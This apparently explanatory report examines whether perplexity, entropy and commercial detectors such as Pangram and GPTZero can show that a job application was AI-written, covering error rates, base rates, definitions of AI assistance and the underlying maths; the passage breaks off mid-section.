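# Can entropy and repetition scores show that a job application was written with AI?

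## What an employer is trying to find out, and the errors a detector can make

AI text detection means judging from wording alone whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by predicting one word after another. Some employers now run job applications through detection software or check them for phrases that models overuse. The result is usually a score or a label, and a text that scores past a set limit is flagged. The employer wants to know about the applicant, but the flag is based only on the wording.

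NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years in professional nonfiction. McGraw submitted a writing sample in the hope of developing a book proposal for a prospective client, and learned by email that several detection tools had marked the sample as machine-generated. She says she wrote all of it herself and believes she lost the job because of the detector results. The client confirmed to NPR that she had screened the sample, but said she chose another writer for experience and fit, and that the results were not the deciding factor.

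No outsider can verify either account. More than one of the client's tools flagged the work, but tools that react to the same habits of style tend to make the same mistakes, so several flags may be only slightly better evidence than one. McGraw assured the client that the work was hers, then did not pursue the matter because she considered the job minor.

### Which texts employers screen, and why

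Writing samples like McGraw's are less common than other application documents. Of the 318 employers who answered the University of Limerick's *Early Careers Employer Survey 2025* (2025), 88% ask graduates for a CV and cover letter, 59% use pre-screening questions and 37% use an application form. In Ulster University's *Graduate Employer Survey Report 2025* (2025), which covers 314 employers in Northern Ireland, 57.3% planned to use application forms and 41.1% cover letters. Applicants use AI for all of these. Gartner (2025), a research firm, found that 39% of 3,290 job candidates had used it while applying. Of those, 54% generated text for a CV, 50% for a cover letter and 36% for a writing sample, which is meant to show how the applicant writes.

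Job applications are hard to judge because they contain little continuous prose, and much of it is formulaic. A CV is mostly fragments, such as job titles, dates and phrases with no subject. An answer to a screening question may be only two or three sentences long. A cover letter is longer, but seldom more than a page, and convention dictates much of its content, so an applicant who follows convention will write predictable prose without AI. Max Spero, the chief executive of the detector company Pangram, told NPR that its product can make mistakes, particularly when there is little writing to evaluate. The evidence on formulaic style comes from academic writing and may not carry over exactly to job applications. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes work by Dalalah and Dalalah, who found that literature reviews were especially prone to false alarms, presumably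 because their formal style resembles a model's output.

One reason employers want to know whether an application was written with AI is the number they receive. British employers received an average of 38 applications per graduate vacancy in 2002/3 and 86 in 2022/3, and the average has since reached 140, according to *5 trends you need to know from ISE's Recruitment Survey 2025* (Tyler, 2025), a summary of research by the Institute of Student Employers (ISE). LinkedIn averaged 11,000 applications a minute in June 2025, up more than 45% in a year, as Fortune (2025) reported from The New York Times. AI is only part of the cause of the rise in graduate applications, which Tyler also attributes to anxious students applying for more jobs, easier online forms and lower entry requirements.

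Employers also want to know how much effort an applicant made. A tailored cover letter used to take some time to write, so it suggested real interest in the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a marketplace that introduced a built-in letter-writing tool in April 2023, and found evidence that employers value letters that engage with the content of the job. When a tool can do the tailoring, a tailored letter is weaker evidence of effort. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, complained to Fortune that AI tools produce such similar letters and CVs that employers can no longer tell applicants apart.

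Employers also worry about applicants' honesty and writing skill. One respondent to the Ulster University survey feared that AI lets students present "a false narrative" with exaggerated experience. Another had found that application forms were now excellently written, but that the people hired because of them wrote noticeably worse at work.

A detector is almost no help in judging honesty, since applicants can invent a job without AI or use AI to describe a real one accurately. Gentle (2026), in *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring*, also distinguishes using AI to tidy a CV from using it to invent qualifications, and argues against trying to identify every CV that AI has touched. AI use is more closely related to effort, but only loosely, since one applicant may spend an hour correcting a model's draft while another copies a template from a website in a minute. The best case for screening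 is to assess writing skill, at least where the job involves writing and the employer wants to see how applicants write unaided. Even then, the employer has to decide how much help matters, because AI assistance ranges from a grammar fix to a full draft.

### Four ways to judge a text

A statistical detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. Perplexity is the average surprisal over the whole text, converted back into a number of equally likely choices, and a low perplexity means predictable wording. Related scores measure how much predictability varies from sentence to sentence, or how often grammatical patterns repeat. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags any text on the wrong side of it, without having been trained on labelled examples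 of human and AI writing. Text from a language model's own training data also tends to score as unusually predictable, a known flaw that the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch described to NPR. That may explain why one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane. An unpublished cover letter should not have this problem, except perhaps where it borrows sentences from a template posted on hundreds of careers websites.

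Style checklists need no model. A recruiter or a simple program looks for words and habits that people associate with AI. Pangram's *AI Cover Letter Checker* (2026) lists a lack of sentence variety, an overly polite or neutral tone, and phrases such as "delve", "tapestry" and "unwavering commitment". It also flags words that a candidate would be unlikely to say in an interview, but many formal letters from any decade contain such words. Rashid, in *How to Check if a Job Applicant Used AI*, a guide from the detector company GPTZero, adds sentences of similar length, groups of three clauses and too many words repeated from the job description. That last sign conflicts with the Freelancer.com evidence, since an applicant who wants to engage with the content of a job will naturally reuse some of the advertisement's words. Rashid also suggests checking whether a generic prompt could have produced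 the CV, but concedes that this will catch people who wrote a generic CV themselves.

Developers train a detector by collecting large numbers of texts labelled as human or AI, from which a classifier learns whatever features separate the two groups. Pangram and GPTZero both sort texts into "AI", "mixed" and "human". The best check on their false alarms is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which ran both products on university admissions essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, when almost any flag had to be a mistake. Very few of those essays received the "AI" label. The error rate rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI use, slightly for GPTZero and much more for Pangram. An employer who rejects only texts labelled "AI" is therefore less likely to reject human writing by mistake than one who also rejects "mixed" texts, but many applicants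 probably send partly assisted text.

Another method is to have a person or a chatbot read the text and give an opinion. Bonnie Dilber, a recruiting leader at Zapier whom Rashid quotes, kept seeing the same answer to the question of why candidates wanted the job, and concluded that they were all using AI. Repetition across applicants is evidence of AI use, but only someone who reads many applications can see it, and a popular template would produce the same repetition. In a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells CV tools, 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members said they had encountered AI-generated CVs or cover letters. They could report only what they had noticed, so the survey doesn't show how many AI-generated applications they missed or how many human-written letters they misjudged. An employer can also paste the text into a general chatbot and ask whether AI wrote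 it. The answer will be fluent, but its error rate is unknown unless someone measures it.

### The four outcomes of a screen

Whichever method an employer uses, each application falls into one of four categories. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 applicants. "Written with AI" here means that a language model produced most of the wording.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
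| Written with AI | 240 (correct flags) | 60 (misses) | 300 |
| Written by a person | 14 (false positives) | 686 (correctly passed) | 700 |
| All applications | 254 | 746 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, so it concerns only the 700 people in the second row. The detection rate is the share of AI texts that it flags, and the AI texts it doesn't flag are misses, or false negatives. The base rate is the share of the pool that was written with AI, here 300 in 1,000. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged applications that were written with AI, so it is calculated down the "flagged" column instead of across a row.

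People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged applicant is innocent. The detector in the table flags 2% of human writers, but a flagged applicant's chance of being innocent may be higher or lower than 2%, because it also depends on the detection rate and the base rate. Bayes' rule combines all three rates to give that chance.

A real employer sees only the totals in such a table, which show how many applications were flagged and how many were not. The employer doesn't know how those totals divide between applications written with AI and those written without it, which is what the screen is supposed to reveal. Freelancer.com is unusual in having logged the use of its own AI writing tool, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* reports that applicants used the tool to write 16.8% of all cover letters. That figure leaves out letters that people drafted in ChatGPT and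 pasted in.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. A miss wastes some of the employer's reading time, or leads to an interview with somebody who writes less well than the letter suggested, while a false positive harms the applicant, who may never learn of it. McGraw found out by email and has since changed how she writes. She avoids certain words and occasionally leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human.

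Employers seem to suspect that they often make this error. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a Greenhouse survey with 500 respondents from the UK and Ireland, in which 89% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because the applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The figure measures belief, and it covers applications that seemed fake to either people or software. Greenhouse also has a product to promote, since its chief executive offers AI voice interviews as the remedy.

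### What vendors promise, and how many employers use detectors

Detector companies make accuracy claims directly to recruiters. *Why Recruiters Need AI Detection* (Akinode, 2026), written for Pangram, claims a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, and calls Pangram the most accurate detector on the market. Pangram's cover-letter page repeats that rate and claims 99.98% accuracy. GPTZero also claims to be the most accurate commercial detector, citing a benchmark called RAID. Rashid's guide demonstrates GPTZero on two texts, a CV written by ChatGPT and the guide itself, and the detector labels both correctly.

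If Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.01% held for job applications, wrongful flags would be very rare. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) reports that the 155 employers in the ISE survey handled over 1.8 million applications. If people had written all of them, that rate would have produced about 180 false positives. But neither of the Pangram pages reports a test on real cover letters or CVs, and Spero's own caution about short texts applies to most of what recruiters read. Independent results give Pangram some support. NPR describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, in which Pangram was the most consistently accurate and caught AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI text. But that is a detection rate on long documents, and it doesn't show how often Pangram would wrongly flag a half-page letter.

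Pangram's advice to recruiters is more cautious than its statistics might suggest. The company says that using a grammar checker should not necessarily disqualify an applicant. When a promising candidate is flagged, it suggests asking about the anecdotes in the candidate's letter.

No survey found for this report counts the employers who run applications through a detector. In the closest one, by Ulster University, 15.9% of employers had considered using detection tools when reviewing applications, 63.7% had not, and the rest did not know. Those who had considered the tools had not necessarily used them. About half of the employers in the same survey suspected that candidates were using AI. The Irish Times' *Employers increasingly concerned about job candidates using AI to write CVs* (2024) reported that some employers in Ireland already used detection software, but did not give a share.

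Other surveys measure practices that are easily mistaken for detector use. Tyler reports that 10% of ISE's employers had banned AI or introduced technical measures to prevent its use, a category that could include much besides detectors. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) reports that a further 29% advised candidates against AI but took no action if they used it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey of 600 American hiring managers in which nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated CV or cover letter, but this figure doesn't show how they would recognise one. Resume Genius found that the most common use of AI was screening CVs, at 58%, but that figure counts AI that helps employers sort applicants, regardless of whether the applications were written with AI.

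## Deciding which kinds of AI help should count

An employer has to decide what "written with AI" means before computing any score, because the definition determines which flags are errors. In the invented table of 1,000 applicants above, a text counted as written with AI if a language model produced most of its wording, and by that definition the detector made 14 false positives. Suppose 10 of those 14 applicants had used a model to correct their grammar. If the employer counts any AI help, those 10 flags are correct, and the detector missed every unflagged applicant who did the same.

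Setting the rule first is also fairer. If an employer hasn't decided what it forbids, almost anything a flagged applicant admits to, even accepting a few suggested commas, will seem to confirm the flag. Nobody asks the applicants who passed whether they used AI, and many of them may have done the same thing.

### One paragraph in five versions

The paragraphs below are invented. The applicant wants a job coordinating volunteers at a food bank, and the advert is for someone organised who communicates confidently and can manage a rota.

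| How the applicant produced it | Paragraph |
|---|---|
| Unaided | I ran the Saturday rota at my local library for two years, it was twelve volunteers and most weeks someone dropped out on the Friday night. I started keeping a list of who lived near enough to come in at short notice and after that we only closed the childrens desk once. |
| Grammar-corrected | I ran the Saturday rota at my local library for two years. There were twelve volunteers, and most weeks someone dropped out on the Friday night. I started keeping a list of who lived near enough to come in at short notice, and after that we only closed the children's desk once. |
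| Reworded by a model | For two years I coordinated the Saturday rota at my local library, managing twelve volunteers and frequent last-minute cancellations. By creating a list of people available at short notice, I significantly reduced disruption, and the children's desk closed only once thereafter. |
| Drafted by a model from the applicant's notes | Coordinating twelve library volunteers for two years taught me to plan for the unexpected. When late cancellations threatened our Saturday service, I built a list of volunteers who lived nearby, ensuring that the children's desk closed only once. |
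| Generated from the advert alone | As a highly organised and confident communicator, I am excited to bring my experience of coordinating volunteers to your team. I have a proven track record of managing rotas that keep services running smoothly. |

The reworded paragraph is AI-rewritten because a person drafted it and a model then changed the wording throughout. The paragraphs drafted from notes and from the advert are AI-generated because a model produced most of their wording. "AI-assisted" covers every version except the unaided one.

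If an employer bans all AI help, only the unaided version is acceptable. If it allows correction but not rewording, the grammar-corrected version is acceptable too. If it allows any help with wording as long as the facts are the applicant's own, only the version generated from the advert breaks the rule, because the model added a "proven track record" with no information about whether the applicant had one.

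The best rule depends on why the employer is screening. An employer who wants to see how applicants write unaided can reasonably forbid AI rewording. One who worries about invented experience should care mainly about paragraphs that AI wrote from the job advert alone.

The reworded paragraph and the one drafted from notes look so alike that a reader with only the finished letter could easily mistake one for the other. Rewording also changed the content slightly. The applicant wrote about people who lived nearby, but the model described them as people who were available and added that the disruption fell "significantly". All five paragraphs are shorter than the 75-word minimum that Pangram set for version 3.1 of its detector.

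### Who had the ideas and who wrote the words

In August 2026 Pangram flagged an opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal* by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller answered, "Of course I used AI." The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece because it gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the episode to distinguish the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose. Pangram and Gigot could both have been right, since Pangram's claim was about the prose and Gigot's was about the ideas. An applicant who had a model write up real notes could offer the same defence.

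Rajendhran and colleagues tested how Pangram 4, an AI detector, treats texts whose ideas and wording come from different sources. They had models write new versions of 500 documents, some human and some AI-generated, from prompts that ranged from a bare topic to a full outline of the original. Even when the full outline came from a human-written document, Pangram 4 flagged 92% of the results. They then asked 17 computer science graduate students and faculty to write 50 stories themselves from outlines of AI-generated stories, and Pangram 4 flagged 8% of those.

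An applicant who asks a chatbot what to say and then writes the letter personally will probably pass a tool that assesses wording, while one with real experience who lets a model phrase the letter probably won't. Neither result is a malfunction, because the tool is assessing only the wording. Entropy and repetition scores have the same limit. They are calculated from the words, so they can only help show who chose those words.

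IdeaLens is designed to detect the source of a document's ideas by reducing the document to an outline and judging the outline. It flagged only 7% of the documents written from full human outlines, and 68% of the 50 stories. Using it on job applications would be risky, though. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on documents of at least 500 words and report that it is weaker on short ones. It also tends to score details as AI when they could apply to any similar subject, and many cover letters that people wrote long before ChatGPT contain such details. General-purpose models can also judge ideas and prose separately. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested this, but did not score Pangram 4.1 on human ideas in AI prose.

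### What detectors do with reworded text

The most detailed evidence on rewording comes from scientific abstracts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15, before ChatGPT existed, and 336 from 2023–25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: a rewording based on the abstract alone, a rewording that also drew on the article, and a new abstract written from the article. The researchers ran all the originals and new versions through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted any score of at least 0.50 out of 1 as a flag.

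| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Reworded from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Reworded with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The older abstracts give the cleanest comparison. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after a model reworded them once, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. The model's changes clearly triggered the flags.

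Whether 64% is a good result depends on whether the rule allows rewording. If the rule forbids it, 64% is a detection rate, and Pangram missed the other 36%. If the rule allows it, 64% of the people who followed the rule were flagged anyway. Karr and colleagues set out both readings and warn against treating them as one measure of accuracy. Their title and abstract lean towards the second, though, and they describe the rewordings as a stand-in for "guideline-compliant" help.

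Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but the prompt told the model to make at least some changes and to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like", without limiting it to grammar. The researchers concede that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. Their figures therefore apply to something like the reworded library paragraph, and we can't tell from them what would happen to the grammar-corrected one.

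Evidence on lighter edits is mixed. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on human essays from an education dataset. It flagged 55% after a language model had made minor corrections, and 94% after a rewrite that kept the content. According to Wiki Education's *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?*, a guide for instructors whose students edit Wikipedia, simple grammar fixes in the writing assistant Grammarly will not typically trigger Pangram, though Grammarly's writing suggestions may. Both could be true, because a grammar checker proposes one change at a time, whereas a chatbot asked for corrections returns a whole new text and may alter more than the person wanted. An applicant who truthfully reports using AI only to fix grammar could have used either kind of tool.

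The flags on unaltered abstracts from 2023–25 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them, but that figure can't be taken as its false-positive rate on recent human writing, because nobody recorded how the scientists wrote those abstracts and some of them probably used AI. The rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of those in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%. Karr and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, and they interpret the gap between fields as a sign that the detectors behave unevenly. But that analysis pooled originals with rewrites, and neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. If formal style alone caused the flags, the detectors should have flagged some of those too. Greater use of AI in those fields seems at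 least as likely an explanation, though the data are not enough to decide between the two.

When Karr and colleagues put the model-written versions through commercial software sold to avoid detection, both detectors missed about 96% of them or more.

The choice of tool also affects which kinds of AI help an employer can detect. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with AI-generated ones and with more than 270,000 AI-edited versions. Their sources were Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts. They built a simple classifier from 14 countable features of style, such as vocabulary variety and sentence length, and compared it with EditLens, a detector trained to measure editing. EditLens is the published research behind Pangram 3.0. The figures below show how often each tool would rank a random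 pair of texts, one of each kind, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Comparison | Simple style features | EditLens, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |

AI-edited text stays close to the human original on simple features. That could help an employer who forbids only AI-generated text, because the style classifier is less likely to mislabel a tidied letter as generated. If the rule also forbids rewording with AI, the same classifier will miss much of the forbidden text, and a detector trained on edited text is the better choice.

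### What "mixed" and "AI-assisted" labels mean

A "mixed" label can describe two different kinds of letter. In one, the applicant wrote the first half and pasted the second from a chatbot, so each sentence has an identifiable author. In the other, a model revised the applicant's whole draft, and nobody could sort the words into human and AI. Pangram's technical account of version 3.0 distinguishes these cases. But according to Pangram's developer guide, its software gives each document an overall label as well as a label for each passage. An employer who reads only the overall label may not learn which kind of letter it is.

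Pangram tries to estimate how much editing a model did when it edited a text throughout. Its developers had models edit human texts with 303 different prompts and measured how much each result differed from its source. They then trained the detector to predict the size of that difference using only the edited version. A cover letter's score therefore estimates how much the letter differs from an earlier draft that the detector has never seen and that may not exist.

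*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the score bands for a version of Pangram released in May 2026 and since replaced. A score of 0.25 or less counted as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more as AI. Because the 0.25 cut-off set a minimum amount of editing, a letter below it was labelled "human" even if a model had changed a few words, so the label doesn't mean that the applicant had no help.

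When it introduced the labels, Pangram (2025) described light assistance as surface changes, including spelling and grammar fixes, updated phrasing and translation. Moderate assistance included changes of tone, restructuring and added detail. Translation doesn't fit well among surface changes, because a model that translates a letter into English produces every word of the English version. One academic who had used a model to translate peer reviews from Chinese reported that Pangram labelled two moderately edited, two heavily edited and only one lightly edited. Spero concedes that separating the categories is "more of an art than a science".

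The labels also depend on the software version and the user's subscription. In Pangram's demonstration, a paragraph that AI had cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52, which version 3.0 labelled lightly edited. Pangram later rescaled its scores, so that result can't be compared with a later 0.52, which would be labelled moderate. When version 3.0 launched, free users by default saw lightly assisted text labelled as human and moderately assisted text labelled as AI-generated. A recruiter with a free account and one with a paid account could therefore have seen different labels for the same letter.

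Labels for single passages need similar care. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes small trials with Pangram 4.1 in which identical sentences changed category when the surrounding text changed. In an article that openly quoted ChatGPT, Pangram classified segments containing some of the quoted passages as human with high confidence. These trials can't give an error rate, but they are a reason not to confront an applicant over one highlighted sentence.

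### Why two detectors can disagree

Suppose a model wrote 60 words of a 200-word letter, or 30%. A detector designed to flag texts with at least 10% AI-written words should flag the letter, while one designed with a 50% threshold should pass it.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found five definitions of AI-generated text in earlier research and added two of their own. Some definitions depend on who produced the words, counted across the whole document, sentence by sentence, or between a fixed number of handovers from person to model. Others depend on what the writer asked the model to do, or on what the AI sentences contribute. The remaining two compare the wording with a collection of human writing, or with earlier writing by the same person. The same text, produced in the same way, can be acceptable under some of these definitions and not others.

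To test this, the researchers had 99 people write essays and scientific texts in an editor that logged every prompt and change. This produced 362 usable texts, about three-quarters of them written jointly with a model. The researchers measured detectors with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Pangram scored 0.85 and GPTZero 0.87 when a sentence counted as AI if a model had produced at least half of it. On the same texts, both fell to about 0.25 under a rule that permitted AI sentences if the writer had asked only for language polishing. Both scored about 0.44 under a rule that forbade only those AI sentences that supplied a key idea or directly answered the question.

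Many employers probably want to enforce something close to those last two rules, but the rules depend on facts that can't be recovered from the finished text, such as the prompt.

Dycke and colleagues also show how a definition can create false positives. When run on whole documents, Pangram flagged 15.5% of the texts that counted as human, and GPTZero flagged 11.5%. But a text counted as human if a model had produced less than half its words, and the researchers treated every detector label other than "human", including "mixed", as a flag. Some of the false positives must have been texts in which the detector had correctly found AI wording.

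The same reasoning may explain part of the gap between Pangram and GPTZero on Karr and colleagues' reworded abstracts. A score of 0.50 can correspond to different amounts of rewording on the two scales. Detectors also make mistakes, and an employer who sees only two conflicting labels can't tell a mistake from a difference in definition.

### Writing a rule that applicants can follow

A rule against "using AI" is too vague to screen against, because it leaves applicants to guess whether a grammar checker counts.

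Universities have had to decide which kinds of AI help count in coursework. The University of Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) treats editing tools such as Grammarly as generative AI, so an instructor's ban on generative AI covers them unless the instructor says otherwise. The university warns that accepting even a few suggestions can get work flagged, and adds, "This is not a false positive". This policy is consistent and clear to students. Pangram's advice to recruiters is more lenient about grammar checkers. An employer could reasonably adopt either position, but has to tell applicants which one.

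A list of permitted products won't clearly separate acceptable help from unacceptable help, because one product can do several kinds of editing. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes a feature that makes suggestions paragraph by paragraph, such as "tighten word choice" and "clarify key argument". An applicant who uses only Grammarly could end up with either the grammar-corrected library paragraph or the reworded one.

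A rule is clearer if it names the changes a tool may make. For a writing sample, an employer might say, "You may use a tool to correct spelling and grammar, but do not ask it to reword or draft any part of this." Applicants can follow that rule, but a detector can check it only roughly because the evidence on minor corrections conflicts. For an ordinary cover letter, the employer might allow any help with wording and require every claim to be true. A wording score can't help enforce that rule. The paragraph drafted from the applicant's notes and the one generated from the advert could both score as AI, but only the second makes claims that the applicant never supplied.

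## Scoring how predictable the wording is

If a rule restricts who chose the words, as it might for a writing sample, a statistical detector can check compliance only indirectly, using word probabilities from a language model. Researchers call this the scoring model. It is usually small and freely available, and it may differ from any model the applicant used.

### From one word to a whole text

At each point in a text, the scoring model gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The surprisal of the word that actually came next is

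surprisal = −log₂(probability of that word)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with a probability of 1/4 has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. A word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero.

The table gives invented probabilities for two short stretches of text. One continues the stock opening "I am writing to", and the other continues "most weeks" in the unaided library paragraph above.

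| Stock opening | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Library paragraph | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apply | 0.5 | 1.00 | someone | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| for | 0.8 | 0.32 | dropped | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.15 | out | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| position | 0.4 | 1.32 | on | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| **Average** | | **0.70** | | | **3.76** |

Perplexity turns the average back into a number of choices:

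perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

The stock opening has a perplexity of 2^0.70, or about 1.6, and the library sentence has one of 2^3.76, or about 13.5. Predicting each word of the library sentence was therefore about as hard as guessing among 13 or 14 equally likely words, compared with 1.6 for the opening.

A detector that flagged everything with a perplexity below 5 would flag the opening and pass the library sentence. But the calculation uses only the words and the scoring model's probabilities, so those four words in "I am writing to apply for the position" score 1.6 whether a person or a chatbot wrote the sentence. A conventional cover letter contains several sentences like this, and each one lowers the letter's average.

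### What "low entropy" usually means

Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects before the next word is known. To calculate it, multiply each candidate word's surprisal by its probability and add up the results:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Suppose the scoring model predicts that the word after "I am writing to" will be "apply" with a probability of 0.5, "express" with 0.4 or "enquire" with 0.1. The entropy at that point is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.36 bits. The entropy is the same whichever word the applicant chooses, but the surprisal is 1 bit for "apply" and 3.32 bits for "enquire".

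Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when one source chooses the words and another supplies the probabilities:

cross-entropy = −Σ q(w) log₂ p(w)

Here q stands for the writer's probabilities and p for the scoring model's. Suppose an applicant would write "enquire" 60% of the time and each of the other two words 20% of the time. The cross-entropy is 2.46 bits, compared with 1.36 bits for words generated by the scoring model. The applicant's own entropy is 1.37 bits, almost the same as the model's, so the cross-entropy is higher because the applicant favours different words, not because the applicant's wording is more varied.

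Nobody knows how likely a real applicant was to choose each word. Simple detectors compute the text's average surprisal under a scoring model, which estimates the cross-entropy between the applicant's word probabilities and the model's. A low score means that the wording is close to what the scoring model would have produced, but it doesn't show that the applicant has a narrow range of wording.

When people say that AI text has "low entropy", they usually mean low average surprisal, or equivalently low perplexity. Entropy in the strict sense is a poor sign of AI. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures on text from five models of the time. It used AUROC, as in the EditLens comparison above, which is how often a method rates a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human text (guessing gives 0.5). Average log-probability (surprisal with the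 sign reversed) scored 0.83 on news, 0.82 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.95 on stories. Strict entropy scored 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38.

Researchers disagree on whether high or low entropy indicates AI-written text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) associated generated text with low entropy, but noted that a 2008 study had found the opposite. Mitchell and colleagues found that high entropy was more often the sign of a machine, and scored it that way. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) then reported an average AUROC of 0.27 for entropy on ChatGPT's output, so far below 0.5 that low entropy was probably the sign of AI there.

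### Why model output tends to be predictable

A language model learns by reducing its average surprisal on a huge collection of text. A perplexity detector measures the same quantity, so a model's own output tends to score as unsurprising. Other models' output often does too. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) suggests this may be because most models have similar designs and learned from similar web pages.

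The way software picks words makes the effect stronger. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most probable words, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to more than p. Both exclude unlikely words that people sometimes use. When Mitchell and colleagues switched from unrestricted sampling to top-k with k = 40, the AUROC of average log-probability on news rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and switching to top-p with p = 0.96 raised it to 0.92.

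Post-training probably matters too, though the evidence is less direct. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models write from the same human openings before and after this stage. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the texts from the original models and 98.5% of those from the post-trained versions, while GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%. Part of the gap is explained by differences in how the two groups' prompts were worded. But when the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, detection rates still rose by 31 to 90 percentage points.

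These results show that post-training gives text a recognisable style, which isn't quite the same as making it predictable. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability, was the only detector in the comparison that did not flag the post-trained text more often. Post-trained text also shared less exact wording with a large collection of mostly human writing from before 2023. Chatbot prose can evidently be very regular without being made up of phrases that people commonly write, and an older scoring model may not give it especially high probabilities.

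### What else changes the score

Detection accuracy depends a good deal on the scoring model. Mitchell and colleagues tested three models in all nine pairings of writer and scorer, and detection worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text. An employer can't ensure that the models match, because the applicant's choice of model is unknown and some chatbots don't release the necessary probabilities. Perplexities from different scoring models also aren't on the same scale, so a threshold set for one can be wrong for another.

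The detector also scores the text without the prompt. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the request, but without it they look like a human's odd invention. ChatGPT's reply had a perplexity well above the average for human writing. Job applicants create the same problem when they give a chatbot their own notes. Details such as twelve volunteers and a Friday-night dropout would be predictable only with the notes, so a model's letter about real experience can score as human.

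An employer has the job advertisement, which is likely to be part of the prompt. Placing it in front of the letter before scoring would make phrases borrowed from the advertisement more predictable, whether an AI wrote the letter or a person carefully tailored it by hand.

The average surprisal is more stable in longer texts. Suppose an unusual surname has a surprisal of 10 bits. It adds 2.5 bits to the average in a four-word fragment, 0.33 bits in a 30-word screening answer, and 0.05 bits in a 200-word letter. Bao and colleagues shortened stories to different lengths and found that their detector became steadily more accurate as the passages grew longer.

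People write some kinds of text more predictably than others, so the accuracy of these scores depends on genre. In the same study, average log-probability separated ChatGPT's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but only 0.88 for answers to biomedical questions. Plain vocabulary, which is common among people writing in a second language, also lowers perplexity. A threshold chosen on short stories could easily flag too many human cover letters.

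### From word ranks to Binoculars

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers and one student entrepreneur tried to correct these weaknesses. GLTR, the earliest of the tools described here, looks at ranks as well as probabilities. A probability is hard to interpret without its context. A word with a probability of 0.05 might be the model's favourite where hundreds of words would fit, or a distant second where another word has 0.9. The rank separates these cases:

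rank = 1 + the number of words that the model considered more probable

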